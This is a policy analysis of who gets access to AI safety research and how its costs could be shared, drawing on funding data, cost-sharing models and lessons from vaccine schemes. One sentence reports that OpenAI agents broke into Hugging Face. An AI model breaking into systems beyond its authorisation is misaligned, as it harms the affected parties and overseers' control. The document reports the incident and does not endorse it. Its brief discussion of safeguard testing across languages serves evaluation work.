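Applicants from poorer countries received 82 of the 140 refusals, or 59 percent, but only 18 of the 60 acceptances, or 30 percent. The simple disparity is 29 points. But among applicants with widely used software, those from poorer countries received 20 percent of both the refusals and the acceptances, and among the rest they received 80 percent of both. The conditional disparity is therefore zero, so the developer treated similar applicants alike. If it had instead accepted 45 applicants from richer countries and 5 from poorer ones among those with widely used software, the conditional disparity would be 10 points, and the developer would need to explain it.

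A result of zero means that the preference for widely used software explains the whole gap, but the developer could still be at fault if that preference isn't justified. The measure also leaves out organisations that never applied because they hadn't heard about the programme or assumed they would be rejected. An evaluator should therefore estimate how many organisations in each country could have used the model safely, and compare that with how many got access.

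Evaluators can test safeguards across languages by giving a model the same requests in each language and having fluent speakers judge the answers. If a safeguard fails on 2 percent of dangerous requests in English and 6 percent in Swahili, it fails 40 more times per thousand such requests in Swahili. They also have to count how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a chatbot that refused everything in Swahili would get a perfect score but be useless.

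For repairs and warnings, the most informative figure is how long people stay exposed to a flaw. Suppose a flaw affects 8 million people in richer countries, where systems are fixed after 10 days, and 2 million in poorer countries, where they are fixed after 100 days. The average wait of 28 days doesn't show that people in the poorer countries wait ten times as long. A developer could report the time from discovery to warning for each country, but only hospitals, ministries and software suppliers know when they installed the fix.

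Publishing such figures carries a risk, because a current list of the countries slowest to install fixes would help attackers. An independent body could hold the details and publish averages for groups of countries once most systems have the fix. Figures on who applied for access and who got it are much less sensitive, so developers could start by publishing those.

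## Who pays, and by what rule

Testing a safeguard in Swahili costs money, and so does helping a small health ministry install a software fix. Frontier developers, a few donors and some governments pay for most safety research today, and each decides how much to give.

### Where the money comes from

Developers probably spend more on safety than anyone else, but they publish few useful figures about it. Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). For research led by AI agents, the share was 12 percent. Both figures may be a little low, because the company counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability research,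 according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a large model, so these shares are a poor guide to how many people work on it.

The shares can be converted into dollars only roughly. Epoch AI, a research group, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Six percent of the training cost would be roughly $250 million, but this applies one week's share from 2026 to the previous year's spending and leaves out salaries. The companies also seem to have few safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

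The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. These figures count money promised during each year, some of which will be paid later. For example, a commitment of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, covers two years.

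The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has figures for eleven philanthropic funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Seven others | $64 million | $80 million |

The funding estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. Many are best guesses, some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and two of the smaller funders have no estimate for 2026. The 2025 estimate for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organization's own figure, perhaps because the two figures cover different grants.

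Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Future growth in the field may depend much more on AI companies' shares. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year and asks how much of it could reach AI safety after donors have sold their shares and chosen their causes.

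Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with the companies' valuations. Redwood, for example, helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and its next large grant could come from a donor whose wealth depends on such companies doing well. The link has some merit, since a boom in AI would bring more money just as the risk grew. But a donor whose wealth is mostly in one developer has a reason to prefer research that doesn't threaten it, and a crash could close laboratories whose work was still needed.

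Public money is harder to add up. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of documented events up to June 2026, attributes $159 million to the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million to the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million to Canada, $20 million to the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million to Australia. These sums cover several years. The compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful, because the count leaves out donors' overall totals. In 2024 and 2025 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $519 million, more than the $335 million the database records from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026.

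In China, independent safety groups have "basically no money", according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The country has 539 billionaires, but the Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly choose established causes such as health and education. A second law from 2016 requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, so a Western foundation can't easily fund these groups instead. State-backed bodies such as the Shanghai AI Lab do most of the safety work, alongside other tasks that compete for the same budget. China's counterpart to the safety institutes abroad is a network of people who work for other institutions. An international fund that gave grants only to independent non-profits would therefore miss most Chinese safety researchers, and one that paid state laboratories would also be supporting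 institutions that build more capable models.

### How funders influence the topics

Funders influence the research agenda most directly when they look for people to fund instead of waiting for applications. The post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes how Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could look for people to fill gaps they had identified. A typical grant now needs active approval from only the person who investigated it and one colleague. This makes decisions quick, which is valuable when the technology changes every few months. It also means that two people in the United States can decide whether a line of research goes ahead, without a vote from anyone in places such as Nairobi or Lima.

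Evidence on how far this changes the field as a whole is mixed. The same donor gave $28 million in recorded technical safety grants in 2024, and 68 percent of it went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to an analysis cited in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*. That is a strong preference, but the recorded grants were a small part of the donor's giving that year. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that money and research topics rarely move together. Interpretability received only about $1 million in itemised grants, yet researchers published far more on it than you would expect from that sum, perhaps partly because developers pay their own interpretability teams and those salaries don't appear in a list of grants.

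Developers can also change their minds. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, in May 2024.

### Four rules and three blocs

In the example of three blocs of countries, without an agreement A would pay for $50 billion of research and B and C would pay for none. A cost-sharing rule has to raise the total to the joint optimum of $75 billion, which would be worth $93.75 billion to A, $56.25 billion to B and $37.5 billion to C.

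If each bloc pays in proportion to its benefit, A pays half the bill, B pays 30 percent and C pays 20 percent. If they pay by ability, each bloc's share of the bill matches its share of their combined income. Suppose that is 60 percent for A, 35 percent for B and 5 percent for C. Responsibility for the risk is harder to measure, but shares of the largest AI computing clusters can serve as a rough stand-in. In this example, A has 75 percent, B has 15 percent and C has 10 percent, which match the shares of the United States, China and everyone else.

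| Arrangement | A, B and C pay | A, B and C gain, after paying | Who would rather have no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement (G = 50) | 50, 0, 0 | 25, 45, 30 | |
| By benefit | 37.5, 22.5, 15 | 56.25, 33.75, 22.5 | B and C |
| By ability | 45, 26.25, 3.75 | 48.75, 30, 33.75 | B |
| By responsibility | 56.25, 11.25, 7.5 | 37.5, 45, 30 | Nobody, but B and C gain nothing |
| A bargain | 62, 8, 5 | 31.75, 48.25, 32.5 | Nobody |

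B and C do better by refusing to pay in proportion to benefit, because A will pay for most of the research anyway. This is true even though the rule sounds fair and gives every bloc back two and a half times what it pays. B will contribute at most 11.25 and C at most 7.5, which leaves A to pay at least 56.25. The cluster shares equal these limits exactly, which is a coincidence of the invented numbers. Under the bargain in the last row, all three blocs are better off.

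Even the bargain can fail, because a bloc may gain more by staying out. If B refuses to join and A and C make their own deal, those two will fund about 64. B will then get a benefit of about 52 without paying, compared with 48.25 under the bargain. If every bloc expects the other two to carry on without it, no division of the 75 will satisfy all three. A treaty that takes effect only when all three have joined solves this, provided that A really would go back to 50 if B stayed out.

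The bargain takes free-riding as its starting point and rewards B and C for giving it up, but it still charges them for a danger that A's developers may have created. A responsibility rule avoids this, but someone has to decide how to measure responsibility. Countries' bills would depend on whether it was measured by computing power, the number of powerful models or past incidents, and a developer could move its chips to a country that pays less.

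### Charging for membership

The fourth rule is to let in only those who pay. B gets 33.75 under the benefit rule, but 45 if it can free-ride. If it can't use the research without contributing, free-riding gets it nothing, so it pays, and so does C. A club can therefore raise the whole 75 by charging members according to benefit, which voluntary contributions can't do.

Suppose C's governments can't pay 15. Shutting C out would lose 37.5 of benefit and save almost nothing, because letting another user have a published method costs almost nothing. A and B would do better to let C in free and split the bill, which would still leave them a combined gain of 75. If they cared only about their own benefits, they would cut the research to 68.75, but this would leave them just 0.6 better off.

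Threatening to exclude countries that don't pay can raise money, but actually excluding them raises none and wastes the benefit they would have got from the research. Yet if a club never excludes anyone, a richer country may also claim to be too poor to pay. The usual answer is to set fees by published national income, so that nobody has to judge each claim. Poor countries would then pay little or nothing, while richer countries would still lose their membership if they refused to pay.

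Membership fees are a poor way to fund research that prevents catastrophes, because nonmembers also benefit from the lower risk. A club could withhold its safety methods from nonmembers, but this would hurt its own members if safety is a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's safety depends on the least safe developer. Fees work better for tools that mainly help their users.

### What rights duties settle

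Human rights law doesn't set anyone's share of the cost, because the Covenant's duties on resources and cooperation don't specify a percentage. Governments can agree on a number, as they did in 1970, when the UN General Assembly adopted a target of 0.7 percent of national income for development aid. But that target is a political commitment, and most rich countries have never met it.

The duties are more useful for ruling out some arrangements. A fee that keeps poor people from an important safeguard would be hard to defend under the Covenant's test for limiting rights, since a lower fee would be less restrictive and cost the members almost nothing. If C took its contribution from the money for its clinics, that could conflict with its core obligations on health. It would also be hard for a fund to justify turning away individual researchers because their government hadn't paid, since they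 can't make the government pay and some may have spent years opposing it.

Non-discrimination doesn't make every exclusion unlawful, however. If B can pay and won't, the others have a legitimate aim in pressing it to contribute. A proportionate way to do so is to withhold things that only its government or companies want, which could include votes on the budget, contracts and first use of the fund's computing cluster. The fund could still send urgent warnings to B's hospitals. This would give B some reason to join, since it would have to pay for a say in governing the research, without making its patients' safety depend on whether it pays.

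Selling votes raises money, but it lets rich governments choose the research topics, and C's people have as much claim to a say as A's. A fund could instead give every member one vote and vary only the fee.

Many ways of dividing the cost remain after these exclusions. In the example, A could pay 67, B 8 and C nothing, and all three would be better off than without an agreement. A could also pay 64 and B 11. The right to science doesn't determine which of the two is correct, so the governments would have to bargain. The duty of participation mostly affects who takes part in that bargaining.

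### How existing schemes divide the cost

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, comes close to charging purely by ability to pay. Its member states contribute roughly in proportion to their net national income, and each has one vote in its council. Associate members pay less and have fewer rights. Companies from member countries have an advantage in winning contracts, but CERN's founding convention requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available, so a physicist in Peru can read a CERN paper whether or not Peru contributes. The model would suit research on interpretability or verification fairly well. It would be harder to apply to dangerous-capability tests, because readers could misuse the results, which is much less of a concern with particle physics.

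ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, uses a cruder formula. The European Union, as host, bears about 45 percent of the construction cost, while China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States each bear about 9 percent, so India pays the same share as the United States. All the members receive the intellectual property, and they contribute much of their share as parts instead of cash. Governments could similarly contribute chips or supervised access to models, though they would first have to agree what a week of access to an unreleased model is worth.

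The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has the best-known fund for bringing poorer countries into a global agreement. Industrial countries have paid into it since 1991, roughly in proportion to their shares of the UN budget, and they agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The fund covers the extra cost to developing countries of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals. Seven governments from each side sit on its executive committee, and a contested vote needs a majority of both groups. The treaty also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which put pressure on them to join. The fund removed poverty as a reason for refusing, and every UN member state eventually joined.

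The ozone fund's approach is harder to apply to AI. The fund paid for known substitutes, and officials could work out what it cost a refrigerator factory to switch. No one can yet estimate the cost of a reliable method for controlling AI agents. A similar fund would work better once such a method exists and the remaining developers need money for engineers and computing power to adopt it.

Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, set out in the 1992 Rio Declaration and the UN climate convention, all states have a duty to protect the climate, but those that did more damage and have more money must do more. The United States said at Rio that it didn't accept any legal liability on this basis. The convention was also weakened by its fixed list of developed countries, which left out China even after it became the largest emitter. A list for frontier AI based on income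 alone would repeat the mistake, because China has some of the strongest developers but a much lower income per head than the United States. Most of the dangerous AI systems don't exist yet, so governments could base payments on what developers build from now on and avoid the kind of dispute climate negotiators have had over a century of emissions.

### Funds that people have proposed

The UN's proposed global fund on AI is the most official of these plans, but it is meant to build AI capacity in developing countries, not to pay for frontier safety research. The target is $3 billion, which António Guterres described as less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*. In 2024 governments asked him only for voluntary ways to pay for such capacity. His July 2025 report on the options aimed for every country to reach a "minimum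 irreducible AI capacity", as Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* puts it. United Nations' *Objective 5.9* lists the report as a completed milestone, but in February 2026 Guterres was still calling for the fund to be created, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

A smaller UN fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund, has existed since 2023. According to its *DCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it planned to support the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2026. That support would help pay for assessing research but not for conducting it.

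In 2024, the Venice scientists called for funds that would pay for research itself. They wanted companies to contribute alongside governments and philanthropists, and the funds to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. They didn't name the fraction or say how contributors should divide the cost. If contributions were voluntary, the funds would meet refusals like B's and C's.

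*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and ITER, that would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. The two main obstacles it identified were that developers might not give the project good enough access to their models, and that moving safety researchers out of the leading companies might do more harm than good. Money alone would not remove either obstacle. A project with $10 billion and no access to frontier models would have to build its own, and several of its members would no doubt be tempted to use them for other purposes. Governments that host developers could offer supervised access as part of their contribution, which would also put most of the burden on the states best able to bear it.

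Governments could instead charge the developers. A levy of 3 percent on Anthropic's 2025 expenses would have raised about $290 million, nearly as much as *A Genealogy of AI Safety* attributes to the five public funders above over several years. A levy makes those responsible pay, and a company can't avoid it by waiting for a rival to pay. But only a government with power over the company can collect it, and that government may prefer to spend the money at home. The company may also raise its prices, in which case customers abroad, such as a clinic in Kenya, would pay part of an American levy.

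Under a windfall clause, developers would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show how this could make a race safer before anyone earns such profits. In their model, the chance that the winner avoids disaster is

safety = Δ ÷ (λ × e), up to a maximum of 1

Here Δ is the leader's advantage over the second-placed firm, and e measures how bad it is for a firm to see a rival win, where 1 means as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies e by λ, which shrinks as firms pledge more, because losing matters less when the winner gives most of the prize away. With an advantage of 0.2 and an e of 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster is 25 percent without a clause. If firms pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well (an e of 0.2 for donations), λ is about 0.56 and the chance rises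 to 45 percent. If they pledge 90 percent, the chance reaches 100 percent.

In Bova and colleagues' proposal, the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, the same solution as for the three blocs. But by the time the winner owes the money, it may be powerful enough to ignore its promise. The clause also can't fund the research that makes the first such systems safe, since the money comes only after someone has built them.

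Countries without frontier developers can't levy much from them, but they are home to some of the developers' customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and members of the European Union should admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet common safety requirements. The same countries could pool money for safety institutes, testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents. This kind of club would threaten to exclude developers rather than the people who need protection. The threat might persuade companies to pay for independent audits, but a country that carried it out would also lose access to their products.

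### Should customers or capability research give up computing power?

A rule for dividing money doesn't specify what a developer should cut to make room for safety. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments push companies to move resources out of the riskiest research if automated AI development crosses a danger threshold. But companies could also take computing power from what they use to serve customers.

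In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) compares these two sources in a model of one laboratory. The laboratory starts by using 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. As in Gan's model of three racing labs, that probability comes from a scenario and isn't a forecast.

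A regulator then tries to lower the risk without taking away more than 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received in those 18 months. That limit equals about two months of average service.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
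| Customers pay, with more safety work early | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |
| Research pays, constant shares* | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

*If customers can't use the computing power that research frees at the end.

At this budget, when the money arrives matters more than where it comes from. Early safety work protects against nearly all the later danger, and customers give up less because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models then. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, this approach lowers it to about 14 percent. Early money is therefore worth more, which is a problem for a field that is waiting for share listings and windfalls.

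Which source is cheaper depends on what happens when capability research is finished. Slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so a unit of computing power taken from research cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than one taken from customers. But it also delays the day when customers get better models and more chips. In the model, the step up in the value of their services on that day is

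√(customers' share afterwards ÷ their share before) − 1

If the customer share rises from 35.2 percent to 95 percent, the step is 64 percent. Delay then does a lot of harm, so customers should pay. If the share rises only to 45 percent, the step is 13 percent and the money should come from research. The answer changes at a step of 34 percent, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5 percent afterwards.

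The answer also depends on the size of the research programme, because taking one percentage point of the total computing power from a larger programme delays it less. Once research uses more than 64 percent of the total, taking computing power from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, whatever customers could do with the chips later. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On those figures, capability research should give up the computing power. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could still be below 64 percent.

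The result depends on how quickly extra service loses value for customers. If it loses value faster than in the main model, research should be cut in every case. If it loses value more slowly, services should be cut even when customers can't use the freed chips. Estimates of how demand responds to price suggest that the value of extra service falls quickly, which favours cutting research. A larger budget for lost services also favours cutting research. Above about 30 percent, cutting research loses less value even if customers could use all the freed computing power, because customers have so little service left to give up.

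Gan asks which source costs less, not who ought to pay. A rule based on responsibility would start with capability research, because the danger comes from there, and on Anthropic's figures the two approaches agree. Where they disagree, the model can't show which customers would lose service, because it treats them as one group. A company short of chips would probably raise prices or limit free accounts, which would affect the nurse in Kenya before a bank in New York. A regulator who wanted customers to bear the cuts could require the company to spread them evenly across countries or to exempt health services.

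## Whether participation and fairness rules worked in shared health research

Nobody has yet applied a worldwide sharing rule to frontier AI safety research, but health agencies have applied such rules to vaccines, virus samples and money for treatment. Participants kept following only some of these rules when doing so became expensive.

### COVAX

In April 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine partnership Gavi and the research funder CEPI launched COVAX, a scheme to buy covid-19 vaccines and divide them fairly between countries. It eventually had 193 participants.

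*Allocation Mechanism for COVAX Facility Vaccines* (2020) set out a formula under which every country would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20 percent of its people. If vaccine was still very scarce after that, countries at higher risk would get doses sooner, though the planners expected a difference of weeks rather than months. They also planned a 5 percent reserve for refugees and other people national programmes might miss.

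Richer countries joined by buying their own doses, while aid donors paid for 92 poorer countries. Fajber (2022) reports in *Business as Usual?* that the richer countries paid $1.60 a dose up front if they committed to buying, or $3 if they wanted the right to refuse particular vaccines. They could order enough for up to half their people, while aid-funded countries could get enough for only 20 percent. Bermudez and Machado (2026) report in *The COVID-19 pandemic and access to vaccines in Latin America* that this made inequality worse.

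These contracts obliged the richer countries to pay for what they ordered, but not to leave any vaccine for COVAX. The countries could still sign their own deals with manufacturers, and the organisers encouraged them to treat COVAX as insurance in case those deals failed, as *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* describes.

The delivery figures come mostly from RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), which the agencies behind COVAX commissioned.

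| Doses for | Planned by the end of 2021 | Delivered by then | Delivered by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid-funded countries | 950 million | 833 million | Almost 1.8 billion |
| Self-financing countries | 950 million | About 120 million | More than 200 million |
| Refugees and others (the reserve) | 100 million | Under 2.5 million | Nearly 2.5 million |
| Total | 2 billion | Almost 1 billion | Almost 2 billion |

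COVAX missed its target by about a billion doses, but roughly four fifths of the missing doses were meant for self-financing countries, many of which had bought vaccine elsewhere. Aid-funded countries got 88 percent of what COVAX had planned for them. The bigger problem for them was that most of their doses arrived late in 2021. Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023) found in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* that the shortage earlier in the year had dire consequences for these countries' vaccination campaigns. By the end of 2023, low-income countries had given a first dose to only 36 percent of their people, partly because demand had fallen by the time supplies were plentiful.

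Advance purchases by rich countries were a large part of the cause. COVAX's designers had expected these purchases but not their scale. By mid-2022 Canada had bought more than 11 doses per inhabitant, while low-income countries in Africa had an average of 0.4, according to Fajber. COVAX supplied only about 13 percent of the vaccine distributed worldwide, so its formula did not apply to the rest. RTI International cites an estimate that about 157,000 more people would have survived if every country had received enough for 20 percent of its people before any country got more.

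Another cause was that COVAX relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, to supply the aid-funded countries. When India halted vaccine exports in 2021, COVAX's contract with the company did not help.

The formula itself was also flawed because, until September 2021, it ignored vaccine that countries got from other sources. Suppose two countries have 10 million people each, and one has already bought enough vaccine for 60 percent of its people while the other has none. COVAX has enough for another 4 million people. Dividing it by population would raise coverage to 80 percent in the first country and 20 percent in the second, while giving it all to the second would result in 60 and 40 percent.

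It is less clear how much a lack of early cash mattered. One official told Bermudez and Machado that Gavi didn't have the money in time to get to the front of the queue. Cooper and colleagues agreed that cash was short but weren't sure that the shortage determined when the doses arrived.

Recipient countries had little part in the design. Gavi's staff chose to settle it quickly with donors and industry, and Cooper and colleagues found that the final version largely reflected the priorities of those involved early. Settling it quickly was understandable in an emergency, and recipients couldn't have stopped Canada or India from acting as they did. But money for delivery wasn't available when the first vaccines arrived, and recipients might well have asked beforehand who would pay for staff and transport.

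Even so, COVAX supplied 79 percent of the vaccine that aid-funded low-income countries received in 2021. Its doses prevented an estimated 2.7 million deaths by the end of 2022, according to modelling that Gavi commissioned.

Fajber argues that COVAX would have worked better if governments had treated their contributions as a human rights obligation instead of charity. But most of them had already formally accepted that obligation. Canada, for example, is a party to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognises a right to health and calls for international cooperation. Nobody could enforce that right in time to stop rich countries from buying vaccines first.

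### The influenza framework

Influenza laboratories need samples of new viruses to track them and develop vaccines. Indonesia, hit hard by bird flu, stopped sharing its samples with WHO at the end of 2006, reportedly because an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* describes the complaint that poorer countries gave viruses away and companies in richer countries patented products that the poorer countries couldn't afford.

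Indonesia resumed sharing some flu virus samples in September 2007. Withholding samples could have endangered people everywhere, including Indonesians. Rich countries resisted binding terms for years. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* notes that when swine flu spread in 2009, affected countries shared their samples without any promise of vaccine in return.

WHO's members agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries send virus samples to a network of laboratories, and companies that want them must sign a contract with WHO. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* reports that vaccine makers typically promise WHO at least 10 percent of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic, either as a donation or at affordable prices. The promise covers vaccine as it comes off the production line, so WHO wouldn't have to wait until manufacturers had filled rich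 countries' orders.

Manufacturers that use the network also together contribute $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. The money pays for laboratories, surveillance and other preparations, with some for responding when a pandemic starts. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 signed contracts, $350 million collected and support for 86 countries. The contracts cover about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production.

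The framework has raised money, but its promised vaccine supply is untested. The world hasn't had an influenza pandemic since the framework began, so no government has yet had to let 11 percent of a factory's output leave the country while its own citizens were waiting. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* describes the financial contributions as not obligatory, although most manufacturers pay.

The contracts apply to physical samples, but *Navigating the policy landscape* explains that genetic sequence data are shared differently. A company that can design a vaccine from a published sequence may not need the sample, which would give it less reason to sign a contract.

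### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members tried to extend this kind of exchange to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its production of relevant vaccines, drugs and tests. It would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices, according to the summary of Article 12 in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (Rebel News, 2026), which is hostile to the treaty.

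As of late 2026, the Pandemic Agreement doesn't bind any country, because countries can't start ratifying it until they have adopted an annex with the details on sharing pathogens. Governments were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. They ended another round of talks on November 13 without a final text and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026).

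The main dispute is about when a company must commit itself. Many poorer countries want users of pathogen data to register and sign a contract before getting access. Richer countries say this would slow research when speed matters most. Their objection is serious because Chinese scientists' early publication of the coronavirus genome helped researchers develop vaccines quickly.

KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by James Love, who also defended the looser definition of a public good. Anyone could use the data, but a company would have to sign a fairness contract before selling the resulting product in a participating country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, an advocacy group, replied that a company could refuse to sign years later, when poorer countries had nothing left to withhold. Love's proposal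 would probably work best if large markets took part, since a company could give up sales in a few small ones.

Governments also disagree about timing. Some want countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a delegate from a developing country who wouldn't accept a duty to share early while rich countries refused to share benefits early. The United States, which has left WHO, is offering individual countries health aid in exchange for pathogen data. These deals may help the countries that sign them, but they weaken the common bargain.

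### The Global Fund's voting seats

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, gives affected people a more direct say. Ten of its board's 20 voting members come from the donor side, including one for private companies and one for foundations. Of the other ten, seven represent developing countries, two represent non-governmental organisations and one represents communities living with the diseases. The communities' representative had no vote until 2004.

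The board tries to reach consensus. If it votes, a decision needs two thirds of each side, so four members on either side can block it when everyone is present. The community member and the two non-governmental members can therefore block a proposal if one developing-country government joins them. Affected people also sit on the national committees that write funding requests.

It is hard to tell whether the seats changed spending. The most suggestive case began in 2017, when the fund offered 20 countries extra money to remove human rights barriers to treatment, such as stigma and police harassment. Countries also had to spend part of their main grants on this work, and spending on it rose several times over. Community and non-governmental representatives had long argued for such programmes, but so had UN agencies and some donors. No study appears to have separated the effect of the seats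 from the effect of the extra money.

Board members can use their votes to influence what the fund pays for, but they can't make donors pledge more. In 2011 the board cancelled a whole round of new grants because donors hadn't provided enough money. Since 2014 a formula based mainly on disease burden and national income has divided most of the funds between countries, which leaves less for any one member to influence.

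### What made the rules bind

| Scheme | What the poorer side could withhold | Contracts with companies | Money in advance | Say for recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVAX | Very little | Purchase contracts, signed during the emergency | Too little at first | Little in the early design |
| Influenza framework | Virus samples | Signed before an emergency | $28 million a year | Votes as WHO members |
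| Pandemic Agreement | Pathogen samples and data | Planned | Not settled | Votes as WHO members |
| Global Fund | Very little | Not central to its rules | Periodic donor pledges | Half the board's votes |

The influenza framework and COVAX differ most in what the poorer side could offer in return. Manufacturers needed the virus samples, so WHO could ask them for a promise in exchange. COVAX could offer manufacturers large orders, but richer buyers could offer larger ones sooner. Having something to trade doesn't guarantee a good deal, however. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* expresses doubt that WHO has used its position as firmly as poorer countries had hoped.

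Contracts matter because a company can sign one even if its home government rejects the underlying treaty. They work best when the company signs before it gets what it wants. They offer much less protection when a government blocks exports, as India's export halt showed, and the influenza contracts could fail the same way.

Having money ready helps a buyer order early, when a small order may secure a place in the queue. Giving recipients a vote helps protect them against bad decisions about how available money is spent. Even together, these would not have been enough for COVAX in 2021, because a buyer can't obtain vaccine that a government won't allow to be exported.

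### What carries over to AI safety research

Vaccine schemes need a formula for dividing doses. Published safety methods don't, so the useful rule for them is a duty to publish.

The pandemic showed why voluntary appeals may not be enough to get companies to share. In 2020 WHO and Costa Rica set up C-TAP, a voluntary pool where manufacturers could share patents and know-how for covid-19 products. Peacock (2022), in *Vaccine nationalism will persist*, reported that it faced significant barriers, partly because many countries had no way to make companies take part. This supports Saksena's complaint that appeals to global public goods tend to leave companies out. A voluntary library of AI safety methods could easily end up holding the methods that developers value least.

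Access to unreleased models and computing power is much more like access to vaccines, so the influenza contracts are a useful precedent. Suppose a developer gives outside researchers 10,000 hours of supervised access to a new model in the eight weeks before its release. A 10 percent rule would reserve 1,000 of those hours for institutes in countries without frontier developers. The contract should guarantee these institutes about 125 hours a week before the release. If their hours came afterward, their findings would be too late to affect the release, much as vaccine doses that arrived in December 2021 were too late for that spring's outbreaks.

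Sharing the reserved hours equally could easily repeat COVAX's mistake of ignoring what participants get from outside the scheme. If Britain's AI Security Institute already has its own agreement with the developer, an equal share would do less good there than at an institute in Nairobi that has no other access.

India's export halt closely resembles the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models. An agreement on access should therefore include the developer's home government, or at least draw on developers in more than one country. The United States and China would be difficult to bind this way, and either would probably accept at most a clause with a narrow emergency exception.

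### What countries without frontier developers could offer

Few of these countries have anything as valuable to a developer as a new virus is to a vaccine maker. The closest equivalent may be private tests. An institute in Kenya could write thousands of dangerous requests in Swahili, keep them secret and run them on a developer's model in exchange for access. The developer would learn where its safeguards fail, and the institute could offer the tests again in a later trade. If the institute published the requests, developers could use them without agreeing to anything. Published gene sequences created the same problem for the influenza framework.

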